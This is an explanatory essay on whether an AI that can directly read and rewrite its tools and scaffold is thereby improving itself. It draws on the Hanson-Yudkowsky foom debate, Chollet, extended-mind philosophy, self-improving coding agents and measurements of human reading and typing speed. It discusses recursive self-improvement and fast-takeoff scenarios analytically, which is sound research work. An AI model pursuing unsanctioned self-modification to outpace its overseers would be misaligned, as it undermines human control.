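# Direct machine access to code and tools compared with human tool use

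## The argument and the dispute it comes from

People use tools through their eyes and hands. An AI system is software, and so are many of its tools, so it can often read, change and run them without a screen or keyboard. Some writers on AI think that, because of this, an AI that improves its tools is close to improving itself, and the long, slow history of human tool-building is a poor guide to how fast AI could advance. Others think the difference between human and AI tool use is smaller than it looks, or that other limits on progress matter more.

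Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon fixing a slow program that she uses to search a large body of code. Her list of matches now arrives in one second instead of ten, but she reads it no faster, and her memory of the code and her skill at judging which matches matter are unchanged. Now suppose an AI agent fixes the same program. The agent carries little lasting memory of the code from one job to the next, so the search results are a large part of what it has to work with. It then uses the faster program for all its later searches, including searches of its own code for things to repair.

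Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, tested a version of the second case. They gave an agent basic tools for opening files, overwriting them and running commands, and had it edit its own program over 15 rounds. The agent wrote itself a tool that searches and summarises code, then a locator that finds where a program defines a given name, which it later reworked twice. Its score on a test of finding definitions rose from 0.33 to 0.40 in the round that added the locator, then varied between 0.34 and 0.43. Robeyns and colleagues attributed the low scores to poor test data. The gain is small and noisy, but the agent did repair the search tool it was using.

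### The parts of an agent

An agent is a system that acts over many steps towards a goal. It has two parts, a model and a scaffold, and the argument depends on which of them changes. The model is the trained neural network that produces the system's output. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training determines and that normally don't change while the system works. The scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness", is ordinary software that holds the prompts, memory and tools and calls the model repeatedly in a loop.

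A language model reads and writes tokens, which are often pieces of words. Its context window limits how many it can take into account at once. In the agent that Robeyns and colleagues built, the window holds the instructions, tool descriptions, open files and a directory listing, followed by a running record of the agent's reasoning and tool results. A file outside the window has no effect on the model until a tool brings it in, so a better search tool can matter a lot. All the improvements in that experiment were changes to the scaffold, while the model's weights stayed the same.

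Recursive self-improvement is improvement that makes a system better at producing its next improvement. People use the term loosely. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) describes an AI system that helps build a better version of itself, which then helps build a still better one, and adds that no system can yet build its successor without significant human involvement. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), notes that people also use the term when AI merely makes human researchers more productive. Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), asks what the "self" refers to, which is worth asking about the search program too. The agent improved a tool if the self is only the model, but it improved part of itself, the part written in ordinary code, if the self includes the scaffold.

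### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the inventor of the mouse

The dispute goes back to a series of blog posts from late 2008 by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky use "foom" to mean a very fast jump in one AI system's abilities, over weeks or hours, that leaves everyone else behind.

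Hanson began with tools in general. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. These relations can form a circle, and when the circle is short and its links are strong, the whole set of tools may improve quickly. He thought these bursts usually run out, and he counted at most three in human history with effects large and lasting enough to substantially change the world's rate of economic growth. He then imagined a company called UberTool that finds a promising set of tools, keeps the improvements to itself and uses each version to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

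His nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to raise people's ability to solve complex problems. Engelbart's team built tools meant to help them build better tools. In 1968 they showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If mutually improving tools could ever put a small group far ahead of the rest of the world, Engelbart's team looked like a good candidate.

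This did not happen, as Hanson pointed out in *Friendly Teams*, posted on 15 November 2008. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Their tools did not seem to have made them radically productive, even at improving those same tools. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a few key insights are not enough. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of toolmakers and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed at what looked implausible for UberTool.

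This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from one case and nobody measured the team's productivity. The group also lost its funding, so its history is a poor test of what compounding improvement might have achieved in another twenty years. The explanation is more valuable than the anecdote because it applies to any toolmaker, however it accesses its tools.

Yudkowsky replied on 26 November. His main point was that Engelbart had underestimated how much thinking goes on in brain processes that people cannot observe in themselves. Being able to cut and paste text beats fighting a typewriter, but it does nothing for whatever in the brain comes up with good sentences and good arguments, so the gain is small where it counts. No software could turn an average user into another Engelbart. For that, Yudkowsky thought, someone would very probably have to rewire the neural circuitry directly,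 and he doubted that "any sense input or motor interaction" could do the job. (He admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper when he described what Engelbart believed.)

Yudkowsky had other explanations too, and one is closer to Hanson's view than the tone of their exchange suggests. Engelbart's group got most of its progress from outside. It bought its chips and electricity, and its better tools improved neither. Yudkowsky agreed that an UberTool would have failed for this reason, but wrote that the situation would change if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual work that the outside world was doing.

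The main reply conflates two handicaps, a limited connection to the world and a brain that can't be modified. Engelbart described the first in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, where he wrote that people act on the world through "limited motor channels" and learn about it through limited sensory ones. Yudkowsky's complaint was about the second. On his account, even a perfect connection would not have been enough for Engelbart, because he still could not have changed his brain, which did most of the thinking. An AI agent that has very fast access to its tools but can't change its weights might then be in much the same position as Engelbart with a better interface.

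### What Yudkowsky thought would be different

On 1 December Yudkowsky described the case he did have in mind. Suppose someone asks a sophisticated AI to write a chess program, which is a job like any other. Writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories is also an ordinary job, except that the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm and can rewrite its code to use the new one. Natural selection designed human brains and programmers design the first AI, but from this point on the AI's ordinary work includes designing itself. He insisted on distinguishing this from human progress in general, because inventing agriculture and using the surplus to feed more inventors does not change the inventors' brains.

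The search program at the start of this section resembles Yudkowsky's memory algorithm, but he was imagining an AI whose thinking consists of algorithms it can understand and rewrite. In present-day agents, most of the ability is in the weights, and the search tool is separate from them.

He compared the feedback to interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, total returns grow in a straight line, *y = mt*. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on what has already built up, *dy/dt = my*, which gives the exponential curve *y = e^(mt)* (taking the starting amount as 1). He did not think anyone could solve equations like these to describe a real self-improving AI, or that a closed loop guarantees fast progress. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, can optimise itself, but it gains speed only once. Eurisko, an early AI program that could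 modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving.

He expected a self-improving AI to either stall or take off. He thought anything in between was very unlikely, since steady progress at a human pace would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. This claim is much stronger than the one about memory algorithms. He argued for it from the history of evolution and technology, which includes no mind that rewrites itself.

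Hanson answered that almost anything can look new or familiar, depending on which features one picks out. He said that growth of one kind had opened new channels for growth before, so the question was how similar those cases were to an AI changing its own design. Yudkowsky thought this a weak response if the chosen description left out the feedback loop in dispute, and neither changed the other's mind much.

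Hanson returned to the subject in 2010 with a comparison to cities, which is also included in the book. New York works well because of a great many details that no one fully understands, and nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a vastly better one overnight. He argued that the parts of a mind also depend on each other intricately, and that minds too improve best by degrees. This applies the earlier point about thousands of small insights to the mind instead of to tools. It is harder to answer than the story of Engelbart, because better access doesn't help with it. A system may be able to edit every line of its own code and still be unable to identify which edits would improve it.

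### Chollet and the tools people already have

Hanson had treated tools as things that people use, but François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library, argued in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that most human intelligence already lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the internet: "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves." Philosophers call a related idea the extended mind. He argued that civilisation has been improving this larger system for a long time, so the recursive loop is already running, and he saw no reason why better brains should change its character.

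He also argued that the loop does not explode because, when one part of a system improves, another part starts to hold it back. Chollet makes the same point in the interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. His doubt was about how fast recursive self-improvement goes, and in the clip he calls the process itself absolutely real.

Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He spent little effort denying that human intelligence is largely external, and instead asked why that would imply slower progress for an AI that has "continuous, high-bandwidth interaction with its own onboard cognitive tools". He agreed that positive feedback loops are everywhere, but argued that some, such as the neutron chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, run far faster than others. He also argued that clever agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often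 succeed, which he took to be why the world economy has kept growing.

Some of Yudkowsky's examples concern the speed of connections. Garry Kasparov once played a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum, led by four chess masters, and he won. Yudkowsky blamed the crowd's loss on the low bandwidth of human speech, which keeps many brains from adding up to one big one. He may be right, but a crowd choosing moves through a forum has other problems too. He also imagined AI researchers running a thousand times faster, able to use computers but not to run new physics or biology experiments, and suggested that AI progress might speed up by a factor of 50. That number is a guess, and he more or less presented it as one.

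His best real-life example was AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. It shows that a machine can overtake a long human tradition without relying on it. However, AlphaGo Zero improved through training, by playing against itself in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, and it built no tools. So it counts against Chollet's general claim that no single system can surpass what civilisation has accumulated, but it is weak evidence about whether access to one's own tools makes the difference.

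The question in the MIRI reply also presupposes the fast connection. Yudkowsky was describing an AI that might exist one day, whereas the agent in the 2025 experiment uses a simpler process. Its model writes a request in tagged text, the scaffold finds the request and runs the tool, and the result comes back into the context window.

### The argument in steps

Put together from Yudkowsky's side of the two exchanges, and adjusted to fit systems that use tools, the argument runs like this:

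1. People reach their tools through slow channels, and they cannot alter the brain that uses the tools.
2. An AI system can read, change and run its tools directly.
3. Its tools are therefore part of what does the thinking, and improving them improves the improver.

**Conclusion:** the history of human tool-building is weak evidence about what AI will do.

The conclusion removes one reason to expect slow progress without giving a reason to expect fast progress. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real and that AI tools are already changing research work, but argues that a fast takeoff does not follow. That view is consistent with the whole argument above.

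Premise 1 makes two claims, and different evidence would count against each. If measurements showed that eyes and hands rarely slow skilled people down, the claim about slow channels would be weaker, or at least less important. The claim about the brain would be weaker if learning to use a tool, such as writing or algebra, changed people's thinking enough to make them much better at inventing the next tool. Yudkowsky partly concedes this. He called science and mathematics discoveries about how to discover, and gave them some of the credit for speeding up human progress. But he thought rewriting the underlying circuitry would be far more powerful, which no one has yet tested on a person.

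The philosopher Nick Bostrom supports premise 2 in a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Bostrom wrote that software is easier to experiment on than living brain tissue, and that a digital mind could have special machinery for programming, as people have for vision. Yudkowsky similarly suggested that an AI might perceive code natively. These claims are about what digital minds could be like. For existing agents, the relevant evidence is more practical, such as how much text can pass between model and tool, how long that takes, and whether the model can make any sense of its own weights. Premise 2 could still be true but would hardly matter if agents did just as well with a human's screen and keyboard as with direct access to files.

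Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, despite its "therefore". A programmer can read, change and run the source code of her own text editor, but few people would call the editor part of her mind. A tool must meet some further condition to count as part of a mind, probably that the system relies on it constantly and that it shapes what the system does next. The same standard has to apply to people and machines. If it is loose enough to include an agent's search program, it may also include the programmer's notes and the library she works from. In that case, Chollet's picture is roughly right, human history is already a history of self-improvement, and the contrast in the argument is only a difference of speed and degree.

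The most direct evidence against premise 3 would be that better tools stop helping on tasks the model does mostly by itself. Robeyns and colleagues saw something like this when they tried their method on hard mathematics and science questions, where scores hardly changed. In many runs the main agent passed the question to a reasoning model, and the researchers suspected that some of the agent's additions interfered with that model.

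It would also count against the premise if agents discarded their tools. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, covers one agent that builds its own utilities for editing and searching code while it works on a software problem, and reuses them mainly in later steps on that same problem. Such tools help solve the problem, but their benefits can't build up much if the tools are discarded afterwards. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes a more favourable case, in which a single agent both solves tasks and edits its own code. One such agent went on to use its text-search tool in ordinary repair work, to find the tests and other code connected with a function it had just fixed. The tool therefore carried over, but this doesn't show whether it made the agent better at its next round of self-improvement. The cleanest test would be to replace an agent's current tools with its earlier ones and see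 whether the improvements it comes up with get worse.

Even if all three premises hold, Hanson's objection can still block the conclusion. If progress in tools depends mostly on thousands of small insights from many different users, the human record remains informative about AI, because quick access to its own code does not give an AI those users. One possible answer is that copies of the AI could be the users. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom points out that software can be copied at will and that the copies might share what each learns.

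But copies may all have the same ideas. Robeyns and colleagues found that one of the main difficulties was getting the agent to think of new and worthwhile changes, and its later ideas tended to be variations on its first ones. A thousand copies with that habit would be a poor substitute for a thousand users. The experiment used models that are now almost two years old, though, so it may be weak evidence about stronger ones.

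## What close coupling means, and when changing a tool changes the user

When people say that an AI has direct access to its tools, they may mean that information passes quickly between the two, or that the AI can rewrite the tool's code, or that it could hardly work without the tool. These claims need different evidence. Coupling is a general word for how closely a user and a tool are connected, and five measures cover most of what people mean by it:

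- Throughput is how much information passes between user and tool each second.
- Delay is how long the user waits for an answer.
- Readability is whether the user can inspect how the tool works.
- Modifiability is whether the user can change how it works.
- Reliance is how far the user's habits or training assume that the tool is there.

A tool can do well on some measures of coupling and badly on others. Mailing a box of hard drives gives high throughput but a long delay, while a doorbell responds at once but carries almost no information.

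The visual cortex is a more important example. In the debate book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky points out that people know what they are seeing but don't know how the visual cortex works. Sighted people rely on it all day to handle a lot of information quickly, but they can't inspect or rewrite it. It is still part of the mind, which few people would say of the programmer's text editor. Being able to read and edit a thing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make it part of a mind, yet these are the advantages writers on AI most often mean when they call an AI software.

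### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that a tool can be part of a person's mind if it plays the right role. They began with the computer game Tetris, where players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her imagination or press a button to turn it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cited estimates by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button, so pressing the button is sometimes faster. Players also press it to find out whether a shape will fit, which is part of working out what to do.

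Now imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would call what the implant does part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no relevant difference between the implant and the button except that the implant is inside the skull, and whether that matters was the point in dispute. Philosophers now call their rule the parity principle: if something outside the head does a job that would count as thinking inside the head, it also counts as thinking.

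The main example in Clark and Chalmers's "The Extended Mind" is about memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. If Otto's brain had been exactly the same but he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked to 51st Street.

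Clark and Chalmers listed four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he put it there because he had consciously accepted it. They were unsure whether the last feature is necessary.

Of the five measures, reliance matters most here. Delay and low throughput matter only if they make the information hard to get. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She may think less efficiently, but she still knows where the museum is. They would hesitate to say so only if she had to struggle to remember and often failed.

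By these standards, an AI agent that looks up one fact on the web and checks it against other sources has not made the web part of its mind. Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would usually fail to meet them for people too, though certain files on a person's own computer might qualify. A file of notes that the agent's scaffold loads at the start of every job is a much better candidate than the web.

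### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think this reasoning rests on what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. They open with a joke about why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answer on Clark's behalf that it "was coupled to the mathematician". They argue that a connection to a thinker, however close, does not make a thing part of the thinker, just as nerve cells connect to the muscles they control without being part of them.

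They argue that avoiding it requires a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process thinking. They admit that psychology has no established account, and they propose that thinking involves representations that don't get their meaning from convention. A stop sign means stop because people agreed that it would, whereas nobody had to agree on what a thought about a tree is about. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from convention, as the stop sign does. Their other argument is that human memory follows psychological laws that, on current evidence, don't apply to notebooks or DVD players.

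Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, argues that the two sides have largely misunderstood each other and that the objection leaves the case for extended minds intact. In a passage Adams and Aizawa quote, he suggests that one theory of how information is stored, transformed and retrieved might cover both Otto's memory and his notebook. They respond that this is possible but the evidence points the other way. Some of their evidence is now out of date, since they cite language and face recognition as things brains can do and electronic devices can't. But a machine may do both and still work very differently from a brain.

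The joke also has a simple answer, which is that something can be part of a mind without having thoughts of its own. No single brain cell thinks that 2 + 2 = 4, but brain cells are certainly part of what does the thinking. This removes the absurdity, but we still need a criterion for what counts as part of a mind, and Adams and Aizawa seem right that close coupling alone can't supply one.

The argument about AI doesn't depend on where minds end. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts the extended view with "embedded" cognition, whose supporters deny that parts of a person's surroundings are literally parts of the mind. Someone who takes the embedded view can still accept that Otto would manage better with a better notebook. The speed of AI progress depends on whether a better tool causes the system to get better at finding its next improvement. A muscle can get stronger while the nerve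 cells that control it stay the same. Similarly, an agent might greatly improve a tool to which it has a very fast connection without getting any better at thinking of improvements.

### A model with a library

One way to measure reliance is to take the tool away and see what the user can no longer do. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) did something close to this with Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications, almost a million words, into passages and put them in a database. When someone asks a question, an ordinary program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's prompt, without changing the model's weights.

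The researchers asked 20 questions with and without the database. When asked who Otto is, the model with the database identified him as the man with the notebook. Without it, and with only a standard instruction to be helpful, the model commented on the Germanic origins of the name. But when the researchers told it to impersonate Clark, the model identified Otto without the database, and some of its other answers were nearly as good as those it gave with the database. It had probably learned much of the material in training. The test was informal, with one answer per question and the researchers themselves as judges. Still, it shows why frequent use is poor evidence of reliance, since Digital Andy consulted the database for every question but hardly needed it for some.

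Smart and colleagues did not think this overlap ruled out an extended mind, since Inga could also choose to use a notebook for things she remembers. They were more troubled that the model never decides to look anything up. Otto opens his own notebook, whereas a separate program searches Digital Andy's database and passes the results to the model. They therefore concluded that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although they noted in a footnote that they disagreed about how much this objection matters. They expected the objection not to apply to newer systems in which the model itself chooses when to search.

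Smart and colleagues' conclusion also depends on treating the model alone as the system. If the system is the model together with the program that calls it, then the system does decide to search. They raise a version of this point themselves when they ask why the model shouldn't count as part of the program's extended machinery, rather than the program as part of the model's.

### When an ordinary job becomes self-modification

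Self-modification is a change that a system makes to the parts that do its own thinking. Suppose Yudkowsky's AI has written a better version of the memory algorithm it uses. Selling the new algorithm to a customer is ordinary programming work, but installing the same code in its own program is self-modification, because the AI then thinks with it.

To explain why this matters, Yudkowsky divided what goes into solving a problem into five levels:

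1. The object level is the problem itself, such as building a bridge.
2. Knowledge is what the solver knows about the world, such as how gravity works.
3. Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to find things out. Science and mathematics are his examples.
4. The cognitive level is the machinery that does the thinking. In people this is the brain's circuitry, which they can't observe in themselves.
5. The metacognitive level is whatever built that machinery, which for people is natural selection.

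He admitted that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. He used "recursion" to mean that the object level and the metacognitive level become the same, as they do when an AI rewrites its own memory algorithm.

Yudkowsky thought that most people, including Engelbart, badly underestimate the cognitive level. He cited the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and the failure of early AI projects that stored large amounts of human knowledge without the machinery to think with it. Both suggest that the machinery matters a great deal. They are weaker evidence that a mind could improve its machinery by editing it, because no chimpanzee or early AI project became intelligent that way.

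Present-day agents don't fit these levels neatly. Training puts knowledge and the ability to use it into the same weights. The scaffold may contain notes about a piece of software, which are knowledge, and advice on how to track down a fault, which is metaknowledge. An agent that improves the advice is doing something more like refining the scientific method than rewiring a brain. But some scaffolds also choose which old notes the model will see, which is much the same job the memory algorithm did. An agent that rewrites that part of its scaffold is doing almost exactly what Yudkowsky described, though most of its thinking still happens in weights it hasn't changed.

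### Otto adds an index

Yudkowsky complained that he kept meeting people who said humanity was already improving itself. Clark and Chalmers give those people a better argument than he allowed for. They conclude that Otto himself is best seen as an extended system, made up of a living body and outside resources. Suppose Otto designs an alphabetical index for his notebook and uses it to retrieve memories more easily. If the notebook is part of Otto, he has modified himself.

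Yudkowsky would answer that "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry", and neither is adding an index. True, but an agent that edits its scaffold isn't rewriting its weights either. If the same standard applies to the person and the agent, either both have modified themselves or neither has.

There may still be a large difference of degree. Otto's notebook only stores information, whereas a scaffold can run searches, test the results and select the model's next input. People also have tools that do work for them, so the comparison depends on how much of the work of finding the next improvement happens in parts that the system can change. An agent that can edit most of what it uses for that work is in a very different position from one that can edit only a notes file. Yudkowsky was imagining an AI that could edit everything it used to find improvements.

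### Tools, scaffolds and weights

An agent can fix a fault in an outside tool, such as a widely used code library, which benefits the agent and everyone else who uses the tool. It can also change its own scaffold, for instance by altering how it shortens its record of earlier work. This may affect every later step, because everything the model reads passes through the scaffold, and a bad edit can stop the agent from working at all. Changing the model's weights, by contrast, alters what the model does with whatever it reads.

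The line between an outside tool and a scaffold isn't always sharp. A search program is an outside tool if the agent calls it on someone else's server, but if the agent keeps a copy among its own code and uses it on every job, the program can reasonably be called part of the scaffold. Who makes the change also matters. When a company's engineers retrain a model, its weights change, but the model hasn't modified itself.

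Smart and colleagues explain that DigiDan, Digital Andy's predecessor, was a model trained further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, so what it learned went into its weights. Digital Andy keeps Clark's writings in a database, which they report works just as well with newer models. Improvements to tools and scaffolds can therefore outlast the model that made them, while a new model may need the extra training again.

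The table scores four cases on the five measures. The scores are rough judgements and would vary with the particular compiler, search service or agent.

| Case | Throughput | Delay | Readability | Modifiability | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer with a compiler | Low, since she types and reads | Seconds to minutes | High if the source code is public | High if the source code is public | High at work, low elsewhere |
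| Otto with his notebook | Low | Seconds | High | High | Very high |
| Agent calling a remote search service | Medium, limited by the context window | Often a few seconds | Very low, since it sees only a description and results | None | Depends on what the model already knows |
| Agent editing its own scaffold | Medium, limited by the context window | Short, though a change may need a restart | High for the scaffold | High for the scaffold, none for the weights | High, since every step uses it |

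The agent with the search service can take in text much faster than Otto can read his notebook, but it can't change the service or see how it works. Otto's scores are closer to those of the agent that edits its scaffold. Both can read and rewrite something they depend on heavily, and the clearest difference between them in the table is speed.

### What the argument still needs

Self-modification doesn't always lead to further self-modification, as the self-optimising compiler and Eurisko showed. Yudkowsky thought that such programs stall because they are weak optimisers with few opportunities to improve, which they soon use up. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which *k* is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is 0.9994 and grows if it is 1.0006. By analogy, improvements keep building on each other only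 if each one leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar value. Yudkowsky gave no way to measure *k* for an AI.

Improvements can also lead to further improvements without self-modification in Yudkowsky's strict sense. He wrote that human knowledge has grown with *k* above 1 while people's brains stayed roughly the same. Scientists found better ways to do science through eyes, hands and speech. Recursive improvement therefore doesn't require a close connection to one's tools. The visual cortex shows that a close connection doesn't bring the power to modify anything.

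Close coupling, self-modification and recursive self-improvement are therefore different, and premise 3, the claim that improving an AI's tools improves the AI as an improver, needs an argument to get from one to the next. Giving an agent back its older tools could show whether its next improvement depends on the new ones. Someone would then have to show that the gain is big enough to produce further gains before the easy ones run out. Direct access makes changes easier to try, but Hanson's doubt about knowing which ones to make would remain.

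## How far senses and hands limit human tool use

The argument's first premise is that people use tools through slow channels and can't alter their own brains. The claim about channels is easier to check, because psychologists have spent decades measuring how fast people read, type and talk.

### Reading, typing and talking

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies totaling 18,573 participants. He estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction, which has shorter words, at 260. At the non-fiction rate, someone would need about 70 hours to read the almost one million words in Digital Andy's database.

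Typing is much slower. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) uses data from 168,000 volunteers who copied sentences in an online test. Dhakal and colleagues were surprised by how many people press the next key before releasing the last one. The average speed in the study was 51 words a minute, and a small fraction of typists reached 120 or more, according to the New York Times (2024). Copying leaves out the time people spend deciding what to write, so these speeds come close to measuring the hands alone.

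Talking is faster than typing but slower than reading. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, cite 160 words a minute as the recommended pace for a talk in English. An average typist produces words about a third as fast as a speaker and about a fifth as fast as she could read them, so the keyboard slows her down when she already knows exactly what she wants to write.

Coupé and colleagues (2019) compared spoken languages in bits per second, because a word carries more information in some languages than in others. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. They multiplied the information in a typical syllable by the number of syllables spoken per second, and got about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, explain that the rates are similar because faster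 languages carry fewer bits in each syllable. That suggests a common limit, though it could lie in the mouth, the ear or the brain.

The estimate of 39 bits per second is probably too high, because it ignores most of the redundancy that lets listeners predict much of what they hear. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo of about 13 bits per second at the level of words.

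### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that almost everything people do deliberately runs at about 10 bits per second. Their first example is an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Although a keyboard has dozens of keys, each new letter of English text adds only about one bit of information because English is so predictable. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random characters.

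The general formula is *I = H(A) − H(A|C)*. *H(A)* is the uncertainty about what a person will do in the next second, and equals −Σ *p(a)* log₂ *p(a)*, where *p(a)* is the probability of each possible action. *H(A|C)* is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. Subtracting it removes variation unrelated to the task. If the typist makes no mistakes, someone with the manuscript can predict every keystroke, so *H(A|C)* is zero.

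The low result might only reflect slow fingers. Zheng and Meister address this with the example of blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one record of 12.78 seconds, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second, with little need to move. Competitors also tend to spend about as long studying as solving, which suggests that their hands are not the main obstacle.

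A cuber has to memorise the cube as well as see it, so memory might be slowing her down. Zheng and Meister therefore looked at a contest in which people memorise a shuffled deck of cards and recall it at least five minutes later. The 2018 world record holder studied the deck for 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. Having to remember for longer evidently doesn't reduce the rate much. But this contest still tests memorising, and people may well perceive things faster than they can memorise them.

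The senses could deliver far more information than behaviour expresses. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the eye's 6 million cone cells, which detect light, can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second per eye. They call the ratio between sensory input and behaviour, about 100 million to one, perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. Part of the gap arises because the figure for the eye includes every signal the cells could send, while the figure for behaviour includes only differences that matter to the task.

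The figure of 10 bits per second is also a rough average. The same method gives about 4 bits per second for the average typist in the 2018 study and about 20 for someone reading at Brysbaert's average speed. Zheng and Meister give a higher range for reading, 28 to 45, based on how long the eyes rest on each spot and how many letters they cover there. They consider many of their estimates reliable to within a factor of two. All these differences are small compared with a gap of a factor of 100 million.

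### Objections to the estimate

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski replied that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement. Xie and Alanwar report that the two neuroscientists think movement control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but he told The New York Times that including the signals people use to stand and walk would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

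Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates that body movement can convey about 465 bits per second. The estimate uses 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, recorded 10 times a second. This figure is too high for such a simplified body because it assumes that every joint can be in any position at any moment, while real postures are much more predictable. However, a real body has many more joints and finer control, which matters a good deal for a carpenter using a chisel and less for someone choosing what to type.

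Jiang (2026) points out a different weakness in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. All these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and devices, so plans or meanings may still form faster in the brain than anyone can express them, and nobody has measured how fast. Jiang doubts that they form orders of magnitude faster, since brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain pace.

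The most likely limit on both reading and listening speed is how fast people understand language. Ordinary speech is much slower than reading, but earlier studies had found that people still understand recordings well at up to 275 words a minute. *A Lingering Question Addressed* found that the most efficient listening rate is very similar to the silent reading rate. Eyes and ears are very different organs, so if the eyes set the limit on reading, there would be no particular reason for the two rates to match.

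A slow channel can also carry more if each symbol stands for more. Xie and Alanwar describe research on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that a computer can check. The length of a definition grows exponentially with the number of layers if every term is replaced with its own definition, but stays roughly constant in the form mathematicians actually write. Programmers do the same when they name a long procedure and then call it by that name. People have been improving this kind of tool for centuries without any faster connection to it, although a reader still has to learn what each name means.

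### How programmers spend their time

Programming is the most relevant kind of tool-building here, and typing takes up little of it. *Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia and colleagues, 2018) logged what 78 professional developers did on their computers over 3,148 working hours, across seven projects. It classified about 58 per cent of the time as understanding programs, 24 per cent as navigating between files and other material, and 5 per cent as editing. An earlier study of 18 developers' activity in their programming software (Minelli and colleagues, 2015) put understanding at about 70 per cent.

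Both studies inferred what programmers were doing from windows, clicks and keystrokes. It's hard to tell from such records whether someone looking at a function is thinking about it, so the share of time for understanding may be too high. The share for editing is more reliable. Both studies also came before AI coding assistants, which have probably made typing matter even less.

If these figures are roughly right, a programmer who could type instantly would save about a twentieth of her working time. Faster navigation could save more, because some of that 24 per cent goes on opening files and scrolling, which a faster connection to the computer could remove, though some goes on deciding where to look. Most of her remaining time goes on understanding the code, and the evidence from reading and listening suggests that a better screen would help only a little with that.

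### Wiring a brain to a computer

Elon Musk has said he founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly because human communication is slow. In 2018 he said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister call the belief behind this claim the "Musk illusion". A person has only one thought at a time, but because her next second could hold any one of about a thousand thoughts, she feels as though she could have them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well for him.

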